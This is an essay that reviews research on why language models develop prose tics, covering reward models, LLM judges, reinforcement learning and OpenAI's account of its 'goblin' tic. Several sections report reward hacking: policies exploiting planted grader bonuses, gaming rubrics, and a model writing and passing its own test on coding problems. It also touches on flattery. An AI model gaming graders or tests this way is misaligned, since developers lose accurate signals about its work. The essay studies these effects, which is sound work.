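If ordinary and expert readers have different tastes, a reward model trained on one group's preferences should predict the other's poorly. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) provide a way to check this. They trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs, each a model-written paragraph and a professional writer's edit of it, with the edit always labeled as better. They then tested it on five sets of human preferences, and Fein and colleagues later ran their Reddit-trained model on the same sets.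 The table shows how often each grader agreed with the human choice.

| Pairs | Who judged | GPT-4o | Skywork reward model | Trained on expert edits | Trained on Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and model passages | Experts | 7.5% | 90.3% | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Long stories, some by models | Experts | 56.2% | 68.1% | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| Model drafts and edited versions | Experts | 37.8% | 54.2% | 72.6% | 47.8% |
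| Two human passages | Experts | 47.7% | 34.0% | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| Two chatbot answers | Public | 55.4% | 55.8% | 51.0% | 53.8% |

The model trained on expert edits does no better than chance at predicting the public's choices, and the model trained on Reddit votes does no better than chance on three of the four expert sets. On the fourth, which compares two human passages, the Reddit model matches the experts' choices as often as the expert-trained model does. Popular and expert taste may therefore differ less about human writing than about machine writing, which was not in the Reddit model's training data.

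A program that only detects machine text got every pair in the first set right, so the experts evidently always preferred the human passage. GPT-4o's score of 7.5%, far below chance, means it chose the machine passage more than nine times out of ten. The expert-trained model's 99.8% is less impressive than it seems, because the model could have reached it by learning to recognize machine prose.

Some graders do not share GPT-4o's preference. The Skywork reward model, which was not trained on these expert edits, chose the human passage 90% of the time, and OpenAI's later model o3 chose it 68% of the time. Reward models therefore don't always favor machine prose, although those trained on Skywork's data rate jargon more highly than people do.

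Machine judges can also come closer to expert opinion than ordinary people do. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o rate 90 poems, then compared the ratings with a measure of quality based on where the poems were published. Both models could match that measure better than non-experts. But place of publication is only a rough guide to quality, and the models may have seen some of the poems before.

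### Novel phrases and failed ones

Overall verdicts don't show which parts of a text a judge misreads. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read passages phrase by phrase. Half of the main set came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and two OLMo models wrote the other half from summaries of those passages. A smaller set included passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. For each highlighted phrase, the writers recorded whether it made sense on its own and in context, and whether it was novel. They gave 8,618 ratings to 2,783 phrases.

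One of GPT-5's characters says "the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The wording is new, but it failed in context. A writer praised the human-written line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", though it is made of common words and word sequences. In the OLMo passages, phrases whose wording was rarer in the models' training text were more likely to fail in context, but the human passages showed no such pattern.

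Saakyan and colleagues then asked five leading models to find the phrases the writers had marked. Their F1 scores, out of 100, were above 40 on novel phrases and below 20 on phrases that failed in context. GPT-5, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 41.3 and 13.5, compared with 9.6 and 2.3 for picking phrases at random. The models did well above chance on both tasks, but they missed most of the failures or flagged the wrong phrases.

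One likely reason is that a reader can spot an unusual phrase by itself but must compare a phrase with the rest of the passage to see that it fails. Another is that the writers rarely agreed about failures. Each writer marked about 8% of phrases as failing in context, so two writers who never marked the same phrase would differ on 16%. The published agreement score implies that they differed on about 14%, so their marks barely overlapped. For novelty, writers with no overlap would differ on 14% of phrases, and they actually differed on about 11%, so there was somewhat more agreement for a model to learn. These estimates are rough because of rounding, but no model could have scored close to 100.

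The researchers also checked whether GPT-5's marks could predict which passages people prefer. Experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 marked more phrases as novel, but the number of failures it marked did not predict their choices. In a set of public votes on chatbot answers, those with more marked failures lost more often. GPT-5's failure marks may therefore match the public's preferences better than the experts', although the two groups judged very different texts.

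This weakness could help explain why GPT-5 gave high ratings to Heilig's literary nonsense. A judge that detects the novelty of "Photons whispering prayers" but not its lack of meaning will count the line as a strength.

### What an author's name changes

Author labels sway models more than people. Haverals and Martin (2026) measured the difference in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, a later version of their study of Queneau's *Exercises in Style*. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage over Queneau's as the better match for a given style.

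| Labels | 556 people | 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels for human and AI authorship changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. One exercise was to write a lipogram, in this case a text without the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. The models chose that attempt 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often under the false label, though only about 30 people saw each version.

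The models' stated reasons changed along with their choices. In a larger experiment with 14 models, swapping the labels reversed the verdict in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 called Queneau's Cockney version "nearly incomprehensible" when it carried the AI label, while other models had praised the same spelling as authentic when the label was correct.

The effect on people may be smaller when they read a single story. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude and told them that a human wrote it, that an AI wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The labels did change readers' estimates of how long the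 story took to write, which were about 6 minutes for an AI and 148 minutes for a human.

A reward model normally sees no author's name during training, so this bias is unlikely to cause tics directly. But it may have affected the experts' judgments, because a reader who recognizes machine prose doesn't need a label. In the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, experts were much less likely to choose passages that detection software confidently identified as machine-written, while general readers' choices hardly changed. The density of clichés accounted for only 16% of the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a single author's books, which made its prose hard to detect, the experts slightly preferred its prose. The experts may have disliked the earlier passages partly because they could tell that a machine had written them.

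The experts' opinion would still be relevant to tics. If they recognized the passages by their overused phrases, they disliked the repetition itself, which a reader new to machine prose can't see.

### When the raters share the taste

Suppose a company collects preference data from general readers like those in that study. Their 57% preference for the model's passage is stronger than the raters' preferences for overused words and for jargon, and training could amplify it in the same way. With β at 0.1, the ratio of the smoother, clearer style to its rival would increase about 20-fold.

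Experts might call the result reward hacking, but the reward model would have matched the ratings it was trained on. As with the taste for familiar text, a more accurate grader would not help. To change the outcome, the company would have to choose different raters or give less weight to a slight majority.

This explanation fits some habits better than others. There is good evidence that ordinary readers like clear, accessible writing, and some evidence that they like long sentences and rich vocabulary. Nobody has shown that they like images that make no sense, and Porter and Machery's participants often complained that the human poems didn't make sense. If GPT-5 had learned its preferences from readers like these, it should have given Heilig's nonsense low ratings, so its high ratings look like an error that didn't come from readers' preferences.

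## What a model learns when it is trained against a story-quality score

People and machine judges often show only a slight preference for an overused word or a smoother style. Reinforcement learning can still turn that preference into a habit in the model, because it makes the same comparison thousands of times and each update builds on the last.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In group-based training, each update makes stories that score above their group's mean more likely and the others less likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this to natural selection, in which a type spreads if it is fitter than average. The standard equation for that process is

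$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here *p*_i is the share of stories of kind *i*, *f*_i is their average reward, and *f̄* is the average over all stories.

Suppose 10% of a model's stories end on a solemn last line, and the grader scores those stories 0.1 higher on average. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.1 means winning 52.5% of comparisons, about the margin by which Juzek and Ward's raters favored overused words. The mean score is then 0.01 above the average for stories without the line, so stories with the line average 0.09 above the mean. Suppose also that each update multiplies the probability of each kind of story by *e* raised to the power of its average score minus the mean, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The first update raises the share of solemn endings from 10% to 10.9%, and later updates raise it further.

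| Updates | Stories with the solemn last line |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 30 | 69% |
| 50 | 94% |

Halving the grader's preference would only double the number of updates needed. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can stop the growth. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, the share would level off at 23%, but at 0.02 it would still reach 94%.

The original version of the group-based method, called GRPO, also divides the distance of each story's score from the mean by the group's standard deviation. This can make a trivial lead count as much as a large one. If four stories score 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, the last one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give the same advantages.

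Real scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the last line, so its share would rise unevenly. Rad and colleagues studied the effect of such noise when answers are simply right or wrong. In their analysis, right answers eventually take over if the checker accepts them even slightly more often than wrong ones, and wrong answers take over if the checker slightly favors them instead. Otherwise, noise changes only how fast this happens. They saw the same reversal when they used a deliberately unreliable checker to train a small model to write Python programs.

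A habit can spread even if it has no effect on the grader's score. If two kinds of answer are equally good and both score above the group's mean, the more common one appears more often in the group and so is reinforced more overall. Rad and colleagues show that the kind that was most likely at the start then comes to dominate. In a toy experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), three correct tokens started out equally likely, but chance differences in sampling still made training collapse onto one of them. A heroine's name could become standard in this way without ever raising a story's score. Both results concern a few fixed options, though. In OLMo 3, reinforcement learning hardly reduced variety, although none of its rewards concerned stories.

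Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a preference in the grader to test whether training would amplify it. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with one planted feature per run. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the combined score kept rising while the normal judge's score stalled or fell. In five of those six, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of when the hacking began.

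In the instruction-following runs, hacking began at step 116 for the chosen words but only at step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the chosen words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise had appeared mostly in bad ones. Hacking starts sooner when a feature already tends to accompany good work, which could apply to ornament in fiction too. In the two runs without hacking, the model probably almost never produced the relevant features by chance, so training had little to amplify. The planted bonus was large, since Wang and colleagues counted any answer with a normal score above 0.5 as a success. The experiment therefore confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how quickly a slight preference would lead to hacking.

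### Two hundred steps on a reward model for stories

Baldo and colleagues observed the process in fiction writing with a reward model that nobody had tampered with. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been post-trained, using LitBench's prompts and the reward model trained on LitBench's Reddit votes. Each of the 200 steps used 32 prompts with 16 stories each, or 102,400 stories in total. To check whether the stories were really improving, they scored versions of the model from different points in training on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark in which another language model grades stories.

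The reward rose throughout, but the benchmark score climbed to 58.9 and then fell, ending at 54.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the same rise and fall for learned reward models in 2022.

By the end of training, almost every story the model wrote for 971 unseen prompts contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of its private reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%, though the reward model never scored the reasoning. Each training update reinforces everything the model wrote before a high-scoring story, including the reasoning. Naming the forum may also have helped, since it identifies the readers whose votes the reward model had learned to predict.

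During a parallel run, a second model, GLM 5.2, read samples of the stories and described 15 habits that seemed to earn high scores. Several involve enlarging a story's stakes or scope. In one story a sheep is a "world anchor" that prevents the destruction of a continent, and in another a good person threatens all of Hell's infrastructure just by being there. Some stories drop their premise and have the hero start a movement that transforms society over decades, which GLM compared to the outline of a TED talk.

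Other habits imitate depth. Characters trade lines that sound profound but contradict each other, as when one says "I want to die" and the other replies "You are dead". They lecture each other on the nature of destruction or the soul. Societies built around toothpaste or bridge engineering turn out to be allegories for a single emotional lesson. Opponents give up their beliefs after one short speech, often in tears. If the hero has done something terrible, a stranger arrives to explain that it secretly saved many lives. The story continues past its natural ending with several paragraphs of sentimental reflection and closes on a poetic line that repeats the moral.

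Some of these habits exaggerate patterns that *StoryScope* found in ordinary model fiction, where narrators often explain the theme and stories often end in acceptance. The habits don't include names like Elara or stock phrases about hammering hearts. The model probably used those before this training began, so the experiment shows how new tics form without explaining the origin of the older ones.

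Reddit's voters probably wouldn't like the new habits. Fein and colleagues found that those voters tend to mark down abrupt turns from despair to hope. The reward model's training pairs also gave longer stories no advantage, yet excessive length was among the first habits GLM found. The reward model had learned from human stories, and its scores may have meant very little once training took the policy far from anything in that data.

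GLM's list is weaker evidence about individual habits because it shows only that they occurred in high-scoring stories. Nobody added or removed a sentimental epilogue to see how the score changed. Nobody tested "galactic" this way either. The reward model may give higher scores to stories set in space, or the word may have spread along with something else that raised the score.

### Penalties written during training

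GLM's list was meant to stop the habits, as part of a method that Baldo and colleagues call Dynalize. Every five steps, GLM gets 32 recent stories, two from each of 16 prompts, with their scores and a label showing whether each scored above its group's mean. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to reward and writes a description of each that another model can check. A flaw must appear in stories for at least two prompts, and a second check discards descriptions that overlap with existing ones. At most one new penalty takes effect at a time.

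A smaller and faster model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then checks every new story against all the current penalties. The reward becomes

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

where *r*_RM is the reward model's score for story *y* written to prompt *x*, 𝓑_t is the set of penalties in force at step *t*, and *h*_j is 1 if the story has flaw *j* and 0 otherwise. A story that scores 12.2 but has four flaws gets 10.2. It loses to one that scores 11 and has a single flaw, which gets 10.5. Penalties that no sampled story triggers any longer are removed.

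With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. The reward model's score averaged 10.93 late in training, compared with 12.19 without penalties. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap of 1.26 corresponds to a prediction that Reddit's voters would prefer the unpenalized run's story about 78% of the time.

Unlike an ordinary grader, GLM reads many stories at once and can detect repetition across them. But the checking model is given only one story, so GLM's instructions require each flaw to be recognizable and harmful within a single text. No penalty mentions the word "galactic"; the closest is for cosmic stakes.

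The method can also penalize a habit only after it appears. Baldo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the model played a counselor talking to patients, with a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, it grew just as fast until one of them explicitly covered that opening. The most common habits never disappeared completely. This may be partly because the penalty is fixed, so a habit that adds more than 0.5 to the reward model's score still raises the total reward.

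An alternative is to correct the reward model itself, which the researchers tried only in counseling. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the better answer was a high-scoring reply free of the known flaws, and the worse one was a flawed reply to the same message. When they trained a fresh policy against the corrected reward model, the score on the outside counseling benchmark again rose and then fell.

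The corrected reward model's exploits were mostly different from the original's. The original had encouraged padding, but one flaw GLM found with the corrected model was excessive brevity, in replies such as "Night." that ended a conversation without warmth. Some exploits remained, including stacking several questions in one reply. The two models were about equally accurate on a test set of ordinary preferences (78.6% for the corrected model and 78.5% for the original), so this test did not reveal that either could be exploited.

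### Whether the stories really got worse

A language model also grades the outside benchmark. That model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties as well, so Dynalize trained the policy to avoid writing that GLM rates as bad. Some of the policy's final lead, 60.5 to 54.8, may come from GLM applying the same standards in both roles.

For counseling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, grade the same conversations. Both sets of grades confirmed that without penalties, quality peaked early and then declined, and that Dynalize ended higher. They did not run this check on the stories, and no human readers compared the stories.

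The decline without penalties is better supported than the gain from Dynalize, because GLM had no influence on the run without penalties. But the peak of 58.9 is the highest of several noisy scores, each based on 96 stories, so it is probably a little too high. Each condition was also run only once, so it is uncertain how much of the four-point fall would recur.

A difference in taste could also lower the scores GLM gives, without any reward hacking. If Reddit's voters really loved galactic epics and GLM didn't rate them highly, training toward the voters' taste would produce stories that GLM scored lower. This is a serious possibility because, in the earlier comparisons, the reward model trained on Reddit votes agreed with experts only at chance level when machine prose was involved.

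Some of the faults would bother readers of any taste, such as stray foreign characters and broken words in the middle of sentences, or a cereal mascot that is called Toby and later "the Tiger". Counting the word "galactic" requires no judge, and a model that writes a galactic story for nearly every prompt has clearly lost variety, even if a forum's readers might enjoy one such story. The evidence that training created a tic is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much training reduced quality.

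### Scoring against a list of criteria

A single score from a reward model gives no reasons, so many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language-model judge checks one at a time. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *s*_k is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if not, and *w*_k is the weight of that criterion.

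A model can game the score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. In medicine with the weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of these newly accepted criteria early in training and 65% at the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

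Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic. A judge of fiction could easily make the last mistake by giving a story full marks for emotional depth just because it talks about grief. In group-based training, one such mistake also affects the other answers in the group, because it shifts the mean score. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that removing a single undeserved credit can make training discourage an answer it would otherwise have reinforced.

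A policy can also game the rubric when the judge makes no mistakes. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and less than 9% to things it should avoid. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than foreseeing every way it can be bad.

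In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a simple defense, which is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step. They drop the same criteria for all answers in a group so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time. They trained models on medicine and science with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions. The table gives Sonnet's average scores late in training for the largest trained model (8 billion parameters).

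| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Peak scores were similar with and without it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria ignored, and 21.5 points with none ignored. In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria gave a worse result than ignoring none.

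Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are absent only 25% of the time. Dropping them together raises this to 50% and improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropout also kept the answers more varied, whereas ordinary training led to templates full of repeated headings. That would be useful against tics, but Yang and colleagues didn't test creative writing.

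### Rubrics for stories

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found opposite results in medicine and creative writing. In medicine, rubric training badly damaged a small model's ability to choose what to tell a patient. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the two criteria that physicians had written for the case. In creative writing, two judges that were given no rubric preferred the trained model to the untrained one almost every time. Its EQ-Bench Creative Writing score rose from 27.9 to 35.0, and to 37.7 when a criterion counted only if the judge accepted all the related criteria in its group.

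The researchers leave the reason open. They found that naming a criterion's subject without developing it raised scores in medicine but had no measurable effect in writing. Adding unrequested material raised scores in both. The small model also started from a low score, so it may have had a lot to learn before gaming the rubric became worthwhile. And since all the judges were language models, they may have rewarded the same surface features as the judge used in training. Nobody counted how often phrases or plots recurred.

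*POLARIS* offers more direct evidence about ornate prose. Its rubric awards up to 100 points for qualities such as a distinctive voice, vivid scenes and emotional richness. The researchers noticed that models trained toward these qualities consistently produced purple prose, so they added a deduction for overwrought language. They also found that the scoring favored shorter stories, which have fewer sentences for the judge to fault, so they scaled the reward by length.

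They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 160 steps, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They added a human-written story to every group of five model stories, so that updates could reinforce writing that the model wouldn't have produced itself. This improved the scores slightly over ordinary group-based training, but the researchers didn't measure whether it reduced tics.

Two human readers, who didn't know which model had written what, independently rated 60 texts by the trained model, the original and a larger model. In overall ratings, the trained model beat the original 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The readers still found its language heavy, full of jargon and too insistent on specific detail. In one story set in Osaka, the air "smelled like ozone, stale ramen broth, and overheated capacitors", and a reader thought many of the story's jokes were forced.

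Training against a score for literary qualities did produce ornate prose here. The score included a deduction for purple prose, but people, not just another model, still noticed some. The researchers give no figures for the purple prose that led them to add the deduction, and they didn't train a matching model without it, so we don't know how much ornament the deduction removed.

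## How a rewarded habit spread through OpenAI's models: the goblin case

Outsiders can rarely trace a commercial chatbot's tic to its cause, because developers keep their rewards and most of their training data private. OpenAI made an exception on 29 April 2026, when it published *Where the goblins came from*, which explains why ChatGPT had begun to fill its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Users had reported lines such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", which Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reprinted.

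### From GPT-5.1 to the "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Some of the increase could have come from a general change of tone, since OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) advertised a warmer model. Nobody at the company found the numbers especially alarming.

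The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which placed a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The one for "Nerdy" asked for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives

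$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that personality. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, but the ratio implies a rough upper limit for the other responses. Even if every Nerdy response had mentioned a goblin once, only about 1.3% of the others would have, and the real figure was surely much lower. Evidently, a tic can annoy people even when nearly all of a model's responses lack it.

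OpenAI argues that an internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. Differences between users could explain some of the concentration, since people who want a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI next compared answers to the same task, which avoids that problem.

### What the reward favored

OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward. Using Codex, the company's coding agent, staff compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately because it tended to score the rollouts with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

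OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but a share of 76.2% requires at least 21. With 21, 16 would have favored the creature words, and coin tosses would match or beat that result about 1.3% of the time. Chance is a slightly better explanation than it would be from that figure alone, because OpenAI singled out this reward after looking at others, but it is still not a good one. The size of the score difference is also unknown.

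The audit doesn't separate the effect of the word "goblin" from that of a playful style. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was for playfulness. Rescoring the same answers without the goblins would have settled this. The policy learns the word either way, but the difference matters for repairs, because a reward for whimsy could go on to promote another whimsical noun. OpenAI did find that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

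It is also unclear whose taste the reward represented. Mother Jones attributes the ratings to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't mention any. The scores could have come from a reward model trained on people's choices or from a language model judging responses against a description of the personality. The case is therefore good evidence that a grader encouraged a tic, but it can't show whether the grader's scores matched what readers like.

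### How the habit escaped its prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But when it tracked the creature words during training, their use rose by nearly the same relative proportion with and without that prompt.

The same relative increase can produce very different absolute increases. Suppose that goblins appear in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and in one of every 10,000 others. If training triples both rates, goblins appear in 156 more of every 10,000 Nerdy answers, but in only two more of every 10,000 others.

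A general shift in the word's logit would change its frequency by the same proportion under both prompts. Adding a constant *c* to the logit of a rare token multiplies its probability by about *e*^*c*, so adding 1.1 roughly triples it under either prompt. Since the same parameters produce both kinds of answer, an update made under one prompt can easily have this effect under the other. But a different reward that favored goblins under all prompts would produce the same pattern. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports none.

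OpenAI thinks later training then reinforced the habit, in a loop with five steps:

1. The reward gives playful answers high scores.
2. Some of those answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. Developers reuse rollouts as example answers for SFT.
5. The model that imitates them produces the word even more readily.

Imitation alone should roughly reproduce the rate in the examples. For the word to keep spreading, the reward or a filter that keeps only high-scoring rollouts has to favor it again in each round. Suppose the word starts in one answer per 1,000 and the reward triples that. SFT passes the new rate of 3 per 1,000 to the next model, and another round with the same reward raises it to 9. If the developer removes the reward before that round, the next model stays at about 3, because the old examples can still pass on the habit.

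This appears to have happened with GPT-5.5, which was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Its SFT data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model used these words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when the company excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. The habit no longer depended on its original prompt. It is less certain how much of it came from the reused answers, because GPT-5.5's early training may also have included the faulty reward.

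### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. If its users had switched to ordinary responses, total mentions of goblins should have fallen by about two thirds, and OpenAI saw a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward and filtered out training examples with creature words.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which covers all animals and creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It appeared twice in the prompt that OpenAI posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Wired reported on the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation.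 The instruction did not change the model's parameters, and OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without it.

One reply on the forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the paperclips*, is named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It argues that OpenAI noticed the leak only because the tic was a single noun that anyone could search for. Similar leaks into formatting, or into how a model frames an ambiguous question, would be much harder to spot. Nobody knows how common those are, but the argument fits The Economist's finding that chatbots had mostly lost their best-known tics and kept less obvious ones. The essay also claims that a leak needs little more than a reward and shared parameters, which is too simple.

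### When a habit stays with its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why some habits spread and others don't. They had a small model answer thousands of ordinary questions and mention goblins in every answer. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it brought up the ancient wisdom of the goblins. They then fine-tuned small open models on these answers under various system prompts and counted mentions of goblins in the models' answers to new questions.

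The table gives the share of answers with a goblin, averaged over three choices of the specific prompt.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then under the specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a model only under a specific prompt barely changed its answers under other prompts. When that prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit also mostly stayed there, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than under other prompts. But when the model had already learned the habit with no system prompt, training under a specific prompt raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

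Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when nobody tells it to be anything else. They argue that training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona changes behavior everywhere, while training under a more distant one has a local effect. The habit did spread when Qwen3-4B was trained under the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. With a penalty for changing how the model answers without a system prompt, the rate under other prompts fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the generic prompt was 61.0%.

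This suggests a more exact version of OpenAI's account. GPT-5.1 was already using "goblin" more often, and later models may have learned from reused rollouts to use the word in ordinary conversation. If so, the habit rewarded under the Nerdy prompt would have spread more easily than in a model with no such history. OpenAI hasn't published the data to check this.

The goblin experiments also used SFT on answers that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI began with a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming problems with a loophole that let the model write its own test and pass it. After training under a prompt for an expert programmer, the model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt with an instruction not to cheat. Rewarded behavior can therefore spread to other prompts without SFT on examples of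 it first, although cheating on a test is very different from using a figure of speech.

### Where the first goblins came from

None of this explains why the word was "goblin". OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and a reward can only amplify words that the model already sometimes produces. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, accepts that an internet trend should have spread evenly but thinks online culture supplied the vocabulary. OpenAI's evidence is compatible with that view because it concerns the increase in the word's use, not its origin. The Nerdy prompt may also have helped. It mentions no creatures, but it tells the model to undercut pretension, and calling an oven a filthy little goblin is an easy way to do that.

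This account depends entirely on OpenAI's audit of itself, which outsiders can't repeat without the rewards and rollouts. Still, the company was describing its own mistake, and its main observations support one another. The words were concentrated in one personality, which pointed to a particular reward. That reward gave higher scores to outputs containing the words, and the words became more common during training. For a tic in a product with hundreds of millions of users, this is unusually good evidence that a grader's scoring made the habit grow. The later spread to GPT-5.5 also fits the idea that models pick up tics from text written by other models.

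### What developers say about other habits

AI companies have been much less specific about the rest of their models' prose. At a developer town hall in late January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy". Altman replied that the company had "screwed up" by putting coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports that he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, an older model. The company's priorities explain why nobody prevented the decline, but not what caused any particular habit.

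OpenAI has since corrected several other habits. In March 2026 it said that GPT-5.2 Instant could sound "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates to reduce overly declarative phrasing, teasers such as "You'll never believe…" and excessive bullet points. In August 2026, OpenAI promised more direct answers with less unnecessary formatting in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. None of these announcements explains what caused the habits.

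An October update to GPT-6 targeted excessive flattery, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Human raters' preferences are an obvious possible cause of the flattery, but the evidence is mixed. The same article describes a Stanford study in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers, while in the controlled pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, people chose the flattering answer only about half the time.

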